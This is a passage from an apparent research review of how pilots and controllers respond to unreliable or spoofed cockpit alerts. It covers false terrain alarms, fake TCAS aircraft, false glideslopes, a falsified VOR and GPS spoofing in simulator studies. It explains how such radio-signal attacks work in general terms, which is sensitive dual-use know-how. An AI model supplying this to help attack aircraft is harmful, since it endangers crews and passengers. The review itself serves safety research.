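If an aid is wrong often enough, people do better without it. Wickens and Dixon pooled earlier experiments in 2007 and put the threshold at a reliability of about 70 percent. Wickens and Colcombe put it at about 75 percent and add that people may keep depending on an aid below that level, even when they would do better to ignore it. Above that level, people do better with an aid than alone, but not as well as they would if they depended on it fully, because they also overrule it when it is right.

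Wickens and Colcombe express the threshold in a second way, as a *d′* ("d prime") of 1.35. This number measures how well an alarm tells danger from safety:

*d′* = *z*(share of dangers that set off the alarm) − *z*(share of safe cases that set it off)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. An alarm that sounds in 75 percent of dangerous cases and 25 percent of safe ones has a *d′* of 0.67 + 0.67, or about 1.35. An alarm that sounds equally often in both has a *d′* of 0 and gives no information.

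The second measure, *d′*, is safer to use when danger is rare. The terrain alarm in the earlier example of a spoofed region sounds on 99 percent of dangerous approaches and 10 percent of safe ones, so it is correct on about 90 percent of approaches, and its *d′* is 3.6, far above the threshold. An alarm that sounded on 10 percent of approaches regardless of danger would also be correct about 90 percent of the time, because most approaches are safe and it would be silent on most of them, but its *d′* would be 0. An operator who knows only that an alarm is "90 percent reliable" therefore cannot tell whether it is useful.

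The crossover is also an average over laboratory tasks in which errors had different consequences. It roughly indicates when a diagnostic aid stops being worth using, but a pilot should not use it to decide whether to obey a terrain alarm, because one missed danger can do more harm than thousands of needless climbs.

### Air traffic controllers and the cry-wolf effect

Laboratory participants show the cry-wolf effect, but they have little at stake and the alarms are often their main source of information. Air traffic controllers are professionals who have evidence besides the alerts. Their computers issue a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come closer than the rules allow.

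Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records around 497 conflict alerts at five American facilities and found that 47 percent of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more true alerts that controllers ignored or answered late, which suggests that controllers had not learned to discount the alerts. Nor did these facilities have more cases in which aircraft came too close. Controllers often acted before the alert went off.

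That last detail probably explains why there was no cry-wolf effect. The controllers were already watching the aircraft on radar, so the alerts mostly repeated what they knew, and they could judge each one on the evidence. The comparison also covered only five facilities, so it could have missed a modest effect. The finding is good evidence that a false-alarm rate near one half need not make skilled people careless when they have another source of information, but it is much weaker evidence about crews who have only the alarm.

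Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of minimum safe altitude warnings in American en-route control were nuisances. The altitude warnings tell a controller that an aircraft is too low. The estimate drew partly on whether and when controllers responded, so it may count some alerts as nuisances that controllers should have acted on.

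In a control system for upper airspace in West Africa, all but two of 315 short-term conflict alerts over 11 months were false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). A controller who ignored every alert would have been right more than 99 percent of the time. The reassuring American result may not hold under those conditions, which are closer to what spoofing does to a terrain alarm. Some airline pilots who fly through spoofed regions silence that alarm.

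### Trust and use among military operators

The early plant studies suggested that people's reported trust in automation could predict how much they relied on it. Two US Army studies with trained personnel give reasons to doubt this.

Ranes and colleagues tested 17 aviators and found that their trust scores did not predict how much they used the automation. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, which involved monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any of the four tasks to the automation at any time, and a prompt invited them to do so when their performance dropped. The researchers recorded who switched the automation on unprompted, who accepted a prompt, and how long the automation stayed on.

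Aviators' use of the automation depended heavily on the task. They switched it on unprompted in 59 of 68 trials for resource management and 51 of 68 for tracking, but in only about 25 of 68 for communications or system monitoring. They were more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. They used the automation about as much when it was right 70 percent of the time as when it was right 90 percent of the time.

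Performance improved by about one point for every additional 10 percent of the time the automation was on. Workload ratings did not fall. The researchers suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation after handing it a task. If so, the study's measure of reliance, time with the automation switched on, does not distinguish aviators who were checking it closely from those who had stopped looking. The team recorded eye movements, which could separate the two groups, but did not include them in this analysis.

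This result does not directly contradict Lee. He modeled how each operator's trust changed across repeated trials with faults and compared trust with self-confidence, which the Army study did not measure. The aviators also had only a few minutes with each level of reliability and may have considered both good enough.

Trust can also be hard to shift. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, gave 22 Army drone operators a target-spotting aid that was either 90 or 70 percent accurate. They designed the experiment to create a difference in trust for use in later research, but the difference they expected did not appear. The most tired operators distinguished more sharply between the good aid and the poor one, but dividing 22 people by accuracy and three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four in each group on average. An attack that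 lowers an aid's accuracy by 20 percentage points could plausibly go unnoticed for the length of a mission.

### Random errors and deliberate ones

Of these findings, those on attention probably apply best to attacks. A crew whose GPS has worked for years resembles the constant-reliability group in the complacency experiment, except that those participants had only 20 minutes to become inattentive and had the task of catching failures. A busy crew that isn't expecting failures should be less likely than they were to notice a subtle falsification. The difference between false alarms and misses should also apply, so spoofing that sets off alarms will gradually reduce compliance, while spoofing that keeps an alarm silent can leave trust unchanged until something goes wrong.

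The reliability figures apply poorly to manipulated inputs because an attacker can change the error rate at any time. Operators can learn the rate of random errors from experience, and the 70 percent crossover depends on such a rate existing.

The errors in these experiments also followed a schedule that did not depend on the operator. In the driving simulator, the second, third, fifth and sixth events were faulty whatever the driver did. An attacker can wait until the operator is busy. If the Army aviators are typical, people are more willing to accept the automation's proposals at such times.

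The experimenters also did not try to make the errors look right. In the complacency experiment, a participant who looked at the gauges could see the malfunction that the automated routine had missed. The controllers could compare an alert with the radar picture. Lee's operators responded to distrust by monitoring more, which is sensible when the display is accurate. If an attacker has falsified the display too, an operator can monitor it closely, find nothing wrong, and may end up trusting it more.

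After an ordinary fault, a run of correct readings is evidence that the equipment works again, so it is reasonable for operators' trust to return gradually. The same run of readings after an attack may only mean that the attacker has paused.

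## Airline pilots facing false alarms and a false glideslope

Unlike the experiments on imperfect automation, *A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) tested how airline pilots respond to attempts to deceive them. The team, from the University of Oxford and armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency, had 30 pilots fly a simulated airliner whose systems behaved as if an attacker on the ground were transmitting false radio signals. The attacks affected three systems: one warns of nearby ground, one prevents collisions with other aircraft, and one guides the aircraft down to the runway.

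All the pilots were qualified to fly the Airbus A320, or had been until they moved to larger Airbuses in the past few years. The captains had a median of 19 years of commercial flying, the senior first officers 6 and the first officers 4.5. The route was London Heathrow to Birmingham, which takes about half an hour, according to *Measuring Operational Realities of Security and Privacy for Deployed Avionics* (Smith, 2018), the doctoral thesis behind the study. Each pilot flew the route four times. The first flight had no attack and let them get used to the controls. Each later flight contained one attack, followed by an interview about what the pilot did and how the attack affected their trust, their workload and the safety of the flight. The experimenter also explained the attack.

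Every pilot met the attacks in the same order, probably the false glideslope first, then the collision alerts and then the terrain alarm, which is how the interview script and a University of Oxford project summary list them. If so, the pilots had already met two attacks when the terrain alarm sounded. They also knew from the recruitment notice that the study concerned aviation cyber security, though not which systems the researchers would attack or when. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest that the pilots' reactions were a best case. A crew on a routine flight would probably take longer to consider the possibility of an attacker.

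Each pilot flew alone. The experimenter pressed buttons when asked and acted as air traffic control, but gave no advice. The simulator ran on two gaming computers with generic controls, and 26 of the 30 pilots said the set-up limited them, including eight who said it limited them heavily. Their main complaints were the controls and the lack of a second pilot.

### The terrain alarm

The ground proximity warning system alerts pilots when the ground is approaching too fast. The function that the researchers attacked uses a radio altimeter instead of GPS, which the look-ahead alarm that Carey heard over Pakistan relies on. The altimeter sends radio waves downwards and measures how long the echo takes to return. At a height *h*, this takes 2*h*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of light.

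On a normal approach an aircraft descends at about 700 feet a minute, so the echo's delay shrinks by about 0.02 microseconds every second. An attacker under the flight path could send false echoes whose delay shrinks by 0.1 microseconds every second, as if the aircraft were descending at 3,000 feet a minute. At a height of 500 feet, an apparent descent that fast is enough to set off the alarm "Terrain, terrain, pull up!"

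In the simulator, the alarm sounded at about 500 feet on the approach to Birmingham. The usual response is a go-around, in which the pilot abandons the landing, climbs steeply and tries again. Below 1,000 feet, however, a crew that is certain of its position may disregard the alarm and land. If the pilot went around, the alarm sounded again on the next approach, 250 feet higher.

| Approach | Pilots | Went around | Landed with the alarm sounding | Switched the system off |
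|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Second | 20 | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Twelve pilots therefore switched the system off. (One passage in the paper implies that 18 did, but 18 is the number who landed with the alarm sounding.)

The pilots who went around on the first approach described the decision as automatic. They began to climb at an average height of 404 feet, with a standard deviation of only 51 feet. Of the ten who landed, seven had recognised the alarm as false, and five said they could disregard it because the weather was good. Three pilots said they would go around instead of landing in a real aircraft, so pilots may comply with the alarm somewhat more often in real flights.

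The alarm was also easier to doubt in the simulator than it might be in a real attack. The simulator played the warning but did not alter the radio altimeter's display, so a pilot who glanced at the height reading saw nothing wrong. An attacker's false echoes could change that reading too.

On the second approach, only one pilot in 20 obeyed the alarm. By then the pilots had flown a circuit and had time to think. They knew the land around Birmingham was broadly flat, some had landed there before, and most of those who switched the system off said they were sure of their position. They therefore had a reason to think the alarm was false and independent evidence that their path was clear.

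Switching the system off is a bigger step than ignoring one alarm, because it removes the warning for the rest of the flight. The eight pilots who landed with the alarm sounding put up with the distraction but left the system on. None of the 12 who switched it off said they would trust it later in the flight. Switching it off could be fatal near mountains or in cloud. Smith's thesis cites the 2012 crash of a Sukhoi Superjet that had not been attacked. Its crew took genuine terrain warnings for false ones and hit a mountain.

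Obeying a false alarm costs comparatively little. By the researchers' figures, a go-around and second approach in a Boeing 737-800 used about $216 of fuel at early 2019 prices, plus the cost of the delay.

### The collision alerts

The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates from the replies whether any will come too close. It first announces "traffic" and marks the other aircraft on the display. If the danger grows, it instructs the pilots to climb, descend or hold their present vertical speed. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate their instructions so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends.

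Pilots must follow an instruction from TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, within seconds, and air traffic controllers may not direct the aircraft while they do so. Smith's thesis describes how aircraft can collide when it is unclear whether TCAS or the controller takes priority. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS.

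TCAS does not check who replied to its queries, so an attacker can invent an aircraft by answering them. The researchers sent up to ten false aircraft towards each pilot, starting once the pilot climbed above 2,000 feet. The false aircraft approached at different speeds, alternately 100 feet above and 100 feet below.

While TCAS was on its full setting, 29 of the 30 pilots followed its instructions, climbing and descending steeply to avoid aircraft that did not exist. But 26 reduced the alert level after an average of 4.5 false instructions. The researchers had expected them to tolerate three or four. The next setting down still announces traffic but gives no instructions. Eleven of the 26 put TCAS on standby, which in effect switches it off. Two of them skipped the middle setting, and the other nine moved from it to standby after an average of about three more traffic warnings.

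The other four pilots stayed on the full setting. Three of them thought the alerts were false but considered it too risky to give up the instructions, and the fourth did not know the simulator offered the lower setting.

Most pilots worked out that the other aircraft were not real. TCAS instructions are so rare that several in half an hour looked suspicious. In a security conference talk on the study, Smith and colleagues mentioned a pilot who had received fewer than ten in 17 years. The controller could not see the false aircraft either, and they moved oddly. The odd movement came partly from the simulator, which sometimes changed a false aircraft's height abruptly while it was still on the pilot's display. A careful attacker might avoid that mistake.

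Another flaw in the simulator may have increased the number of pilots who switched TCAS off. According to Smith's thesis, the display kept showing the instructions even after a pilot had chosen the setting that should remove them. Some pilots may then have switched to standby because this lower setting had not stopped the distraction.

Even after they recognised the alerts as false, the pilots differed on what to do, and several said that no checklist exists for false TCAS alerts. Most continued on their route. Six manoeuvred to avoid the false traffic, some by climbing above their planned altitude, and two turned back to Heathrow. An unnecessary manoeuvre can bring an aircraft close to real traffic, set off genuine alerts in other cockpits, and injure passengers who are out of their seats.

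Many pilots described reducing the alert level as a trade-off. They thought losing some protection was better than letting the need to answer every alert distract them from the rest of the flight. *Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, calls the lower setting "a fair balance" because the pilot still sees surrounding traffic. Standby is harder to defend, since TCAS is the last protection against a collision if the controller makes a mistake.

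One pilot compared the alerts to "crying wolf" and said that crews might start to disbelieve TCAS even though they must still follow it. This situation separates compliance from trust more clearly than most laboratory tasks do. A pilot can follow the fourth instruction exactly without believing it, so a researcher who recorded only the climbs and descents would miss any loss of trust.

### The false glideslope

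The third attack set off no alarm. The instrument landing system guides an aircraft to the runway with two radio signals. The *localiser* shows whether the aircraft is left or right of the runway's centre line, and the *glideslope* shows whether it is above or below the correct descent path. The glideslope transmitter, beside the runway, sends two overlapping beams with different tones, and the aircraft is on the path when it receives both at equal strength.

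An attacker near the airport can send a copy of the glideslope that leads to a different point on the ground. In the simulator, the false signal led to a point 2.05 kilometres beyond the proper touchdown point, at the far end of the runway. An aircraft that followed it all the way down would have too little runway left to stop.

Both paths slope at 3 degrees, so they are parallel, and the false one is higher by a constant amount:

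extra height = 2,050 m × tan 3° ≈ 107 m, or about 352 feet

The same calculation gives the aircraft's height at any distance from the proper touchdown point.

| Distance to the proper touchdown point | Correct height | Height on the false path | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 3,439 ft | 3,791 ft | about 10% |
| 10 km | 1,719 ft | 2,072 ft | about 20% |
| 5 km | 860 ft | 1,212 ft | about 40% |
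| 2 km | 344 ft | 696 ft | about 100% |

Far from the runway, the error is small compared with the aircraft's height. The needle stays centred and the rate of descent is normal, so neither reveals the error. Pilots learn to recognise one natural kind of false glideslope, caused by ground reflections, by its slope of 9 to 12 degrees, but the manipulated glideslope has the usual slope.

Pilots could detect the attack with two independent checks. They could compare their height with the one on the approach chart, or look at the row of four lights beside the runway. A pilot on the correct path sees two red and two white lights, while one who is much too high sees four white. According to the researchers' conference talk, these lights were key to identifying the problem. Many pilots said everything had seemed fine until the lights came into view.

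All 30 pilots noticed that something was wrong. Four could see the runway well enough to correct their height with a steep descent and land. The other 26 went around at an average height of 930 feet, just over a minute before touchdown at the normal rate of descent. The heights varied widely, with a standard deviation of 236 feet. *Safety vs. Security* describes two groups, one that went around quite early and another quite late.

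A go-around takes a few seconds to prepare, so the average pilot decided at about 1,000 feet. According to Smith's thesis, crews often make a final check at this height that the approach is stable, which forces a decision. This routine check may therefore have led pilots to go around as much as suspicion of the signal did. That is encouraging, because crews that have never heard of glideslope spoofing still make the check. It also suggests that some pilots would have continued for longer without the check.

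For their second approach, nine of the 26 pilots used satellite navigation, eight used the localiser without the glideslope, six flew by sight, two asked a controller to guide them by radar and one used a radio beacon. Three broke off this approach too and landed on the third.

The eight who kept the localiser had concluded that only the glideslope was faulty. They trusted one signal and not the other, which is the functional specificity that Lee and See recommend. They were right, but they were assuming that the attacker had left the localiser alone. Most of the rest avoided both signals, which was safer if they could not tell how far the problem extended. The nine who changed to satellite navigation were relying on another signal that an attacker can falsify. Smith and colleagues mention that the attack might aim to drive crews towards a second method that the attacker has also compromised.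 The runway lights and the controller's radar would be much harder to falsify from outside the airport.

### Trust, workload and perceived safety

The interviews asked the same questions about each attack. The table gives the number of pilots, out of 30, who gave each answer.

| | False glideslope | Collision alerts | Terrain alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least some distrust of the systems | 23 | 29 | 29 |
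| Much distrust | 5 | 19 | 10 |
| Significant increase in workload | 6 | 16 | 13 |
| The attack made the aircraft less safe | 19 | 28 | 14 |
| Very confident that their response was the best one | 21 | 12 | 24 |

The collision alerts had the worst effect on every measure. They continued through much of the flight, and each one required a manoeuvre. The terrain alarm led nearly all the pilots to distrust the system, but fewer than half thought the aircraft was less safe. Pilots are meant to respond to the alarm with a steep climb, which is itself a safety manoeuvre, although some worried that it might take them into other traffic.

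A third of the group responded to the terrain alarm by landing on the first approach and the rest climbed away, yet twenty-four pilots were very confident about their response.

The false glideslope caused less distrust partly because some pilots correctly blamed the ground transmitter. The interview asked whether the attack had affected their trust in "your systems", and these pilots could reasonably answer no. Even so, 25 of the 26 who went around said they would not use the glideslope again later in the flight.

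The paper reports that last answer as a measure of trust, but the interview question was about reliance, since it asked whether the pilot would use the glideslope again or turn the other systems back on. Of the 26 pilots who had reduced the TCAS alert level, 22 said they would not restore it. These answers are better evidence of how long disuse might last than the distrust ratings are, but they are still pilots' predictions rather than observed behaviour.

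Smith and colleagues did not measure trust before the attacks or on a later day, and they describe their ratings as temporary trust limited to the scenario. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) also cites earlier experiments in which trust in a system fell after a simulated attack. But a pilot who distrusts TCAS ten minutes after false alerts may trust it fully a week later, when it is working normally again.

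The pilots rated the change in their workload as a significant increase, some increase or none, so their answers cannot be compared with NASA-TLX scores. They also flew alone, which probably made every attack seem more demanding than it would in an airliner, where a second pilot would take over some of the work. The person who ran the experiment also conducted the interviews, so the pilots may have given the answers they thought the researcher wanted.

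### Loud and quiet attacks

The terrain and collision attacks set off conspicuous alarms, and in both, pilots moved from compliance to disuse. They obeyed the alarms at first, then came to believe they were false and silenced or ignored the system. *Safety vs. Security* reports that 38 percent of cases ended with a safety system switched off, which matches 23 of the 60 flights with these two attacks.

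Most pilots made the change after a single terrain alarm, but only after four or five collision instructions. One likely reason is that the rules let pilots ignore a terrain alarm close to the runway if they are sure of the aircraft's position, whereas they must follow a TCAS instruction. Pilots could also check their position by looking outside and using their knowledge of the airport, but it is harder to be sure that no other aircraft is nearby. A go-around also gave them several minutes to think, while the false aircraft kept coming.

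Requiring pilots to obey the instructions may even have encouraged disuse. Pilots could not decline one instruction and wait to see whether the next was more believable. To stop obeying, they had to turn the instructions off altogether, which meant losing any genuine ones later in the flight. An attacker who wants to disrupt traffic needs only the first few alarms, because pilots obey them, while one who wants to leave an aircraft without protection has to continue until the pilot turns the instructions off.

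Every alarm in the study was false, and no real aircraft or hillside appeared after a pilot had switched a system off. The study therefore measures how readily pilots abandon a safety system under attack, but not how often doing so would be a mistake or how much harm the resulting loss of protection would cause.

The false glideslope came with no alarm to obey or silence, so the pilots relied on it until an independent source contradicted it. They then differed in when they broke off the approach and what they used instead. Part of the contrast in timing with the terrain alarm comes from the study design, because that alarm gave every pilot the same moment to react to. The variety of second approaches is better evidence of the pilots' uncertainty, because all 26 had seen the same false signal at the same airport.

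Pilots found the glideslope attack fairly easy to manage once they had diagnosed it, and some had encountered faulty glideslopes on real flights. The study had no comparison flights with an ordinary fault, so it cannot show how much harder a deliberate attack is to diagnose. The conditions also made the attack easier to handle, because good visibility below the cloud let pilots see the runway lights and the false path took them too high, leaving room to climb away. Several pilots said a path ending short of the runway would be far more dangerous, because the approach could look normal until very late. In fog, or during an automatic landing, a crew might not see the lights in time, and a crew short of fuel might have only one more attempt.

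Smith and colleagues left out attacks meant to cause a crash because they could not fairly judge a lone pilot's emergency response on unfamiliar controls. Their ranking of the false collision alerts as the most serious attack therefore applies to disruption in clear weather. In bad weather, the false glideslope could well be worse, since it depends on the pilot not seeing the runway.

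## Workload, attention and trust when a navigation instrument is falsified

Smith and colleagues collected no ratings of workload or trust from flights without an attack. In the study by Gontar and colleagues, some pilots flew an approach with a falsified radio beacon, and a comparison group flew the same approach with a true one. Each pilot also received a warning of a cyber-attack on one flight but not on another, so the warning was correct for some pilots and false for the rest.

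### A beacon needle that swings too early

The beacon was a VOR, a ground station whose signal shows an aircraft its direction from the station. When the aircraft passes overhead, a needle in the cockpit swings 180 degrees. On this approach to Munich, the pilots flew towards the beacon and had to turn left 3.8 nautical miles before reaching it, so the needle should never have swung. For the attack group, it swung 8 miles before the beacon. A pilot who believed it would conclude that they had already passed the turn and turn left at once, about 4 miles too early.

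The attack left several independent checks in place. The paper describes no change to the distance readings, which should still have shown about 8 miles to the beacon. Pilots could also tune in other beacons or descend below the cloud and look at the ground. Gontar and colleagues aimed for a task that about half of the attacked pilots would fail, because differences between groups are hard to see if everyone succeeds or everyone fails. The failure rate therefore reflects how hard they made the task, not how often such an attack would work on real flights.

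The researchers recruited 22 pilots and excluded one who did not meet the entry requirements, leaving 10 in the attack group and 11 in the other. The pilots thought the study was about cockpit design. Each flew five times, including three ordinary flights meant to disguise the other two. The researchers disconnected the autopilot so the pilots had to fly by hand while working on the problem. After each flight, the pilots filled in the unweighted NASA-TLX and a German version of the twelve-item trust questionnaire. A head-mounted tracker recorded where they looked, and the analysis covers the 25 seconds after the attack began.

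On the flights without a warning, the attacked pilots rated their workload at 48.9 out of 100, against 24.1 for the others. Their trust in the aircraft's systems averaged 3.95 out of 7, against 5.49. They spent 35 percent of their gaze on the basic flight instruments, which show speed, height and attitude, while the unattacked pilots spent 60 percent. They looked more at the navigation instruments, which took 47 percent of their gaze, against 27 percent for the others.

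Looking at the navigation instruments was sensible, since the contradiction was there. It was also risky, because a pilot flying by hand who neglects speed and height may not notice them drifting. The study does not show whether this happened, because Gontar and colleagues judged performance only by whether the pilot turned in the right place and did not analyse how accurately the pilots held their speed or height.

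### Correct and false warnings

The controller radioed a warning to the pilot 11 miles before the beacon, which was 3 miles before the needle swung. He said that the aircraft was suspected to be under a cyber-attack that might have compromised its systems. He then cleared it to land and said that no further radio contact was allowed, for security reasons.

| | No attack, no warning | No attack, false warning | Attack, no warning | Attack, correct warning |
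|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0–100) | 24.1 | 37.0 | 48.9 | 41.7 |
| Gaze on navigation instruments | 27% | 23% | 47% | 39% |
| Correct turns | 11 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Incorrect turns | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The false warning raised workload by about 13 points, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The correct warning lowered it by about 7 points, but this result is much less certain. It reached the usual threshold for significance only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that the warning might raise workload. A two-sided test counts differences in either direction, and one this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

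It is still plausible that a warning reduces workload. An unwarned pilot who sees the needle swing has to think of possible causes and test them, which is hard work according to both Grazioli's model of deception detection and the cue-clarity account. A warned pilot already has a possible explanation but still has to decide whether to turn, which may be why warned pilots' workload stayed well above that of pilots on an undisturbed flight.

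Trust did not measurably recover. That is understandable, because a correct warning of an attack is a reason to distrust the equipment. A pilot who has just heard that the systems may be compromised, and then sees a needle swing where it should not, has good grounds for agreeing that "the system is deceptive". The warning can make the situation easier to handle while also confirming that the distrust is deserved. It would have helped pilots to distrust the beacon and keep trusting everything else. The questionnaire gives one overall score for "the system", so it could not have detected that change.

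The study was also too small to rule out a modest recovery in trust. Averaged across attacked and unattacked pilots, trust was almost the same with and without the warning, and the gap between the two groups was statistically significant only without it. This pattern would fit a small gain in trust with the warning among attacked pilots and a similar loss among the others.

Pilots made 15 correct turns with a warning and 15 without, from which Gontar and colleagues conclude that the warning had no overall effect on decisions. The totals are equal because, with a warning, three more attacked pilots turned correctly and three fewer unattacked pilots did. Neither change alone is good evidence that the warning affected decisions. If only three pilots in a group behaved differently on their two flights, and each was equally likely to do better or worse with the warning, all three would change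 in the same direction one time in four.

The difference in success rate between attacked and unattacked pilots comes entirely from the unwarned flights, where 4 of 10 attacked pilots turned correctly, compared with 11 of 11 unattacked ones. With a warning, the rates were practically the same, at 7 of 10 and 8 of 11. Gontar and colleagues also write that the attack lowered the success rate regardless of the warning, but these counts don't support that. Their significance test pools the two flights and so counts every pilot twice. Testing only the unwarned flights counts each pilot once and gives a stronger result, with a probability of about 0.4 percent that chance would produce so large a difference.

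If the results are taken at face value, correct warnings prevented a wrong turn on 30 percent of attacked flights, and false warnings caused one on 27 percent of unattacked flights. Such warnings would have to be correct nearly half the time to avoid causing more errors than they prevented. The exact figure is unreliable with so few pilots. But because attacks are rare, most warnings would probably be false, so the errors they immediately cause matter.

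The false warning also cut the share of gaze that unattacked pilots gave to the basic flight instruments from 60 to 39 percent, nearly as low as under a real attack. The drop is non-significant according to the paper's discussion, but the paper's own test gives p = 0.024. It is unclear where the pilots looked instead. By the paper's definition, the shares for flight, navigation and system-status instruments should add up to 100 percent, which would leave 38 percent for the status displays. But according to the discussion, pilots looked at those displays less than on an undisturbed flight, so either that figure or the discussion must be wrong.

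Trust did not fall measurably after the false warning. Gontar and colleagues suggest that one false alarm is too few for a cry-wolf effect, and that the controller's tentative wording may have limited the loss of trust. Even the first false warning can therefore do harm by making pilots search for something that isn't there, long before they learn to ignore such warnings.

### What the warning left out

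The warning indicated that something might be wrong, but it did not name the affected instrument, list what still worked or recommend a course of action. The pilots said afterwards that they would have liked to be told which components were affected and what the consequences might be.

The controller's message was also misleading because it referred to the aircraft's own systems, when the attacker had falsified a ground station. A pilot who took the message literally might have doubted the distance reading in the cockpit, which was one of the best pieces of evidence that the needle was wrong.

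*Joint Recommendations for Aviation Cybersecurity* (Nyikos, Schwindt and colleagues, 2022) comes from an American aerospace manufacturers' association and the main North American pilots' union. It cites an industry standard under which an alert about a security event should tell the crew how the event affects safety and what they can still use to fly safely. For the Munich approach, a better warning might have been a message that the beacon was unreliable and that the crew should turn on the controller's instruction. Nobody has tested such a message in this scenario, so it is uncertain how many of the wrong turns it would have prevented.

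The ban on radio contact makes the effect of the warning even harder to interpret. A pilot who doubts a navigation instrument would normally ask the controller for a radar check, but the warned pilots lost that option just as they learned they might need it. Some of the extra workload after the false warning may therefore have come from the radio ban, and a correct warning might have improved decisions more if pilots had been allowed to ask the controller.

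### Unequal groups and two flights

Besides the attack, the groups differed in experience and age. Pilots in the attack group had flown about 6,060 hours on average and had a mean age of 38, compared with about 950 hours and a mean age of 28 for the others. Gontar and colleagues had assigned the pilots at random, but random assignment can easily leave such small groups unequal. One pilot in the attack group had 23,000 hours, which raised that group's average.

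If experience helps, the more experienced group should have coped better, and the study understates the harm of the attack. Experience could also be a disadvantage, because pilots who have spent years flying with an autopilot may find it harder to fly by hand and navigate by needles. It could also affect how much a pilot initially trusts cockpit systems. The pilots also filled in both questionnaires after the three ordinary flights, which would have provided a baseline for each person, but the published analysis compares only the two experimental flights.

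This problem affects the findings about the warning less, since each pilot flew both with and without one. However, the attacked pilots met the same false swing twice on the same approach, and those who had the warning on the first flight already knew on the second that an attack was possible. Gontar and colleagues do not report the two orders separately, so it is unknown how much pilots learned from their first attempt.

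Individual pilots also varied more than the paper seems to suggest. It labels its measures of spread as standard deviations, but they match its significance tests only if they are standard errors, which describe the uncertainty of an average and are about a third as large as standard deviations in groups of ten. On that reading, there is good evidence that an unannounced attack increased workload, but the size of the increase is uncertain, probably somewhere between 10 and 39 points.

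The control group flew with a working beacon. The unwarned pilots would have seen the same thing if an ordinary defect at the ground station had made the needle swing. Their higher workload and lower trust are therefore effects of a misleading instrument, whether the cause is manipulation or a defect.

### Student pilots and false GPS readings

In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux and colleagues tested 30 student pilots at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida. Seven were beginners without a licence, 14 had a private licence, and nine had a commercial licence or an instructor rating. The pilots flew three short flights with falsified data in a simulated Cessna 172, a small single-engine aircraft.

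On the first flight, from Naples to a small airport at Fort Myers, the display gave a false course, distance and time to go, which would take an unsuspecting pilot to a larger airport nearby. On the second, an approach to Tampa in bad weather, the displayed speed was too high and the heading led towards the left of two parallel runways instead of the right. On the third, the displayed speed dropped to 60 knots and then to zero soon after take-off from Daytona Beach.

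The average response times were 52 seconds for the beginners, 47 for the intermediate group and 42 for the most advanced. More advanced groups responded faster, as one would expect, but the paper's test does not show that expertise made the difference. Its *F* of 221.90 comes from comparing the level numbers 1, 2 and 3 with the three average times, so it shows only that the times are larger than the level numbers. A proper test would compare the differences between the groups with the variation among pilots within each group, which the paper does not report. The ten-second gap between seven beginners and nine advanced students could be real or due to a few slow individuals.

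The students' actions give somewhat better evidence that experience helped. The researchers classed each flight as a success, a failure (the pilot was misled) or a danger, such as a steep dive to recover speed that the aircraft had never lost. Failures and dangers were associated with lower expertise. More experienced students were also more likely to call on the radio when unsure, although the experiment had no controller to help them. Each student contributed three flights to these counts, so the association rests on fewer independent observations than there were flights.

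Durieux and colleagues report that all participants seemed at first to assume that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. This assumption was reasonable on the second and third flights, although they treat it as a lack of awareness of spoofing. A light aircraft measures airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air, so a false satellite signal can alter the ground speed that a GPS receiver calculates but cannot make the airspeed indicator read zero. A student who knew this had good reason to reject spoofing as the explanation.

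On the first flight, the simulator let the researchers falsify the main flight display but not the moving map beside it, which kept showing the aircraft's true position and track. Anyone who compared the two could see the aircraft leaving its route. A real spoofing attack would normally move the aircraft's symbol on the map as well, so students might do worse against one.

A researcher measured attention by watching the students' eyes and timing their glances with a stopwatch. The students spent 70.7 percent of their measured gaze time on the main display and a few related readings. Those who looked there more tended to take longer to detect the problem, but this correlation accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation in detection time. Differences between students were large, and a stopwatch cannot reliably separate glances that last a fraction of a second.

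Gontar and colleagues found a figure of 60 percent for pilots whose beacon was working and 35 percent for pilots under attack without a warning. The paper describes its own figure of 70.7 percent as consistent with the 60 percent, which it wrongly attributes to "spoofing scenarios without warning". Comparing it with the correct figure of 35 percent, if it shows anything, suggests that the results are inconsistent. The categories also differ. In the Cessna, the falsified readings were mostly on the main display, while in the Munich study the falsified needle belonged to the navigation instruments. In both experiments, pilots may simply have looked at whatever was behaving strangely.

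A second comparison has the same fault. The students rated their confidence in GPS at 4.78 on a scale from 1 to 6, which the paper contrasts with 5.59 out of 6 for attacked professionals. The original score is 5.49 on a scale from 1 to 7, and it again comes from the pilots who were not attacked. Both averages are about three-quarters of the way up their scales, so there is almost no difference between them. The study cannot show how spoofing affected the students' trust, because they gave their ratings before flying, or their workload, because no one flew without spoofing.

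A single analyst also recorded whether each student showed signs of four cognitive biases. Starting an engine-failure procedure, for example, could count as a sign. Signs of *confirmation bias*, looking for evidence that supports one's first idea, were about equally common at every level of expertise. Signs of overconfidence, fixation on one source and clinging to an initial assumption were rarer among advanced students. Durieux and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated these codes and offer them only as ideas for further research. The same action can have several causes. A student who opens the throttle when the speed reads zero may be ignoring contrary evidence or taking the safest immediate precaution against a stall.

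### Noticing an anomaly and diagnosing an attack

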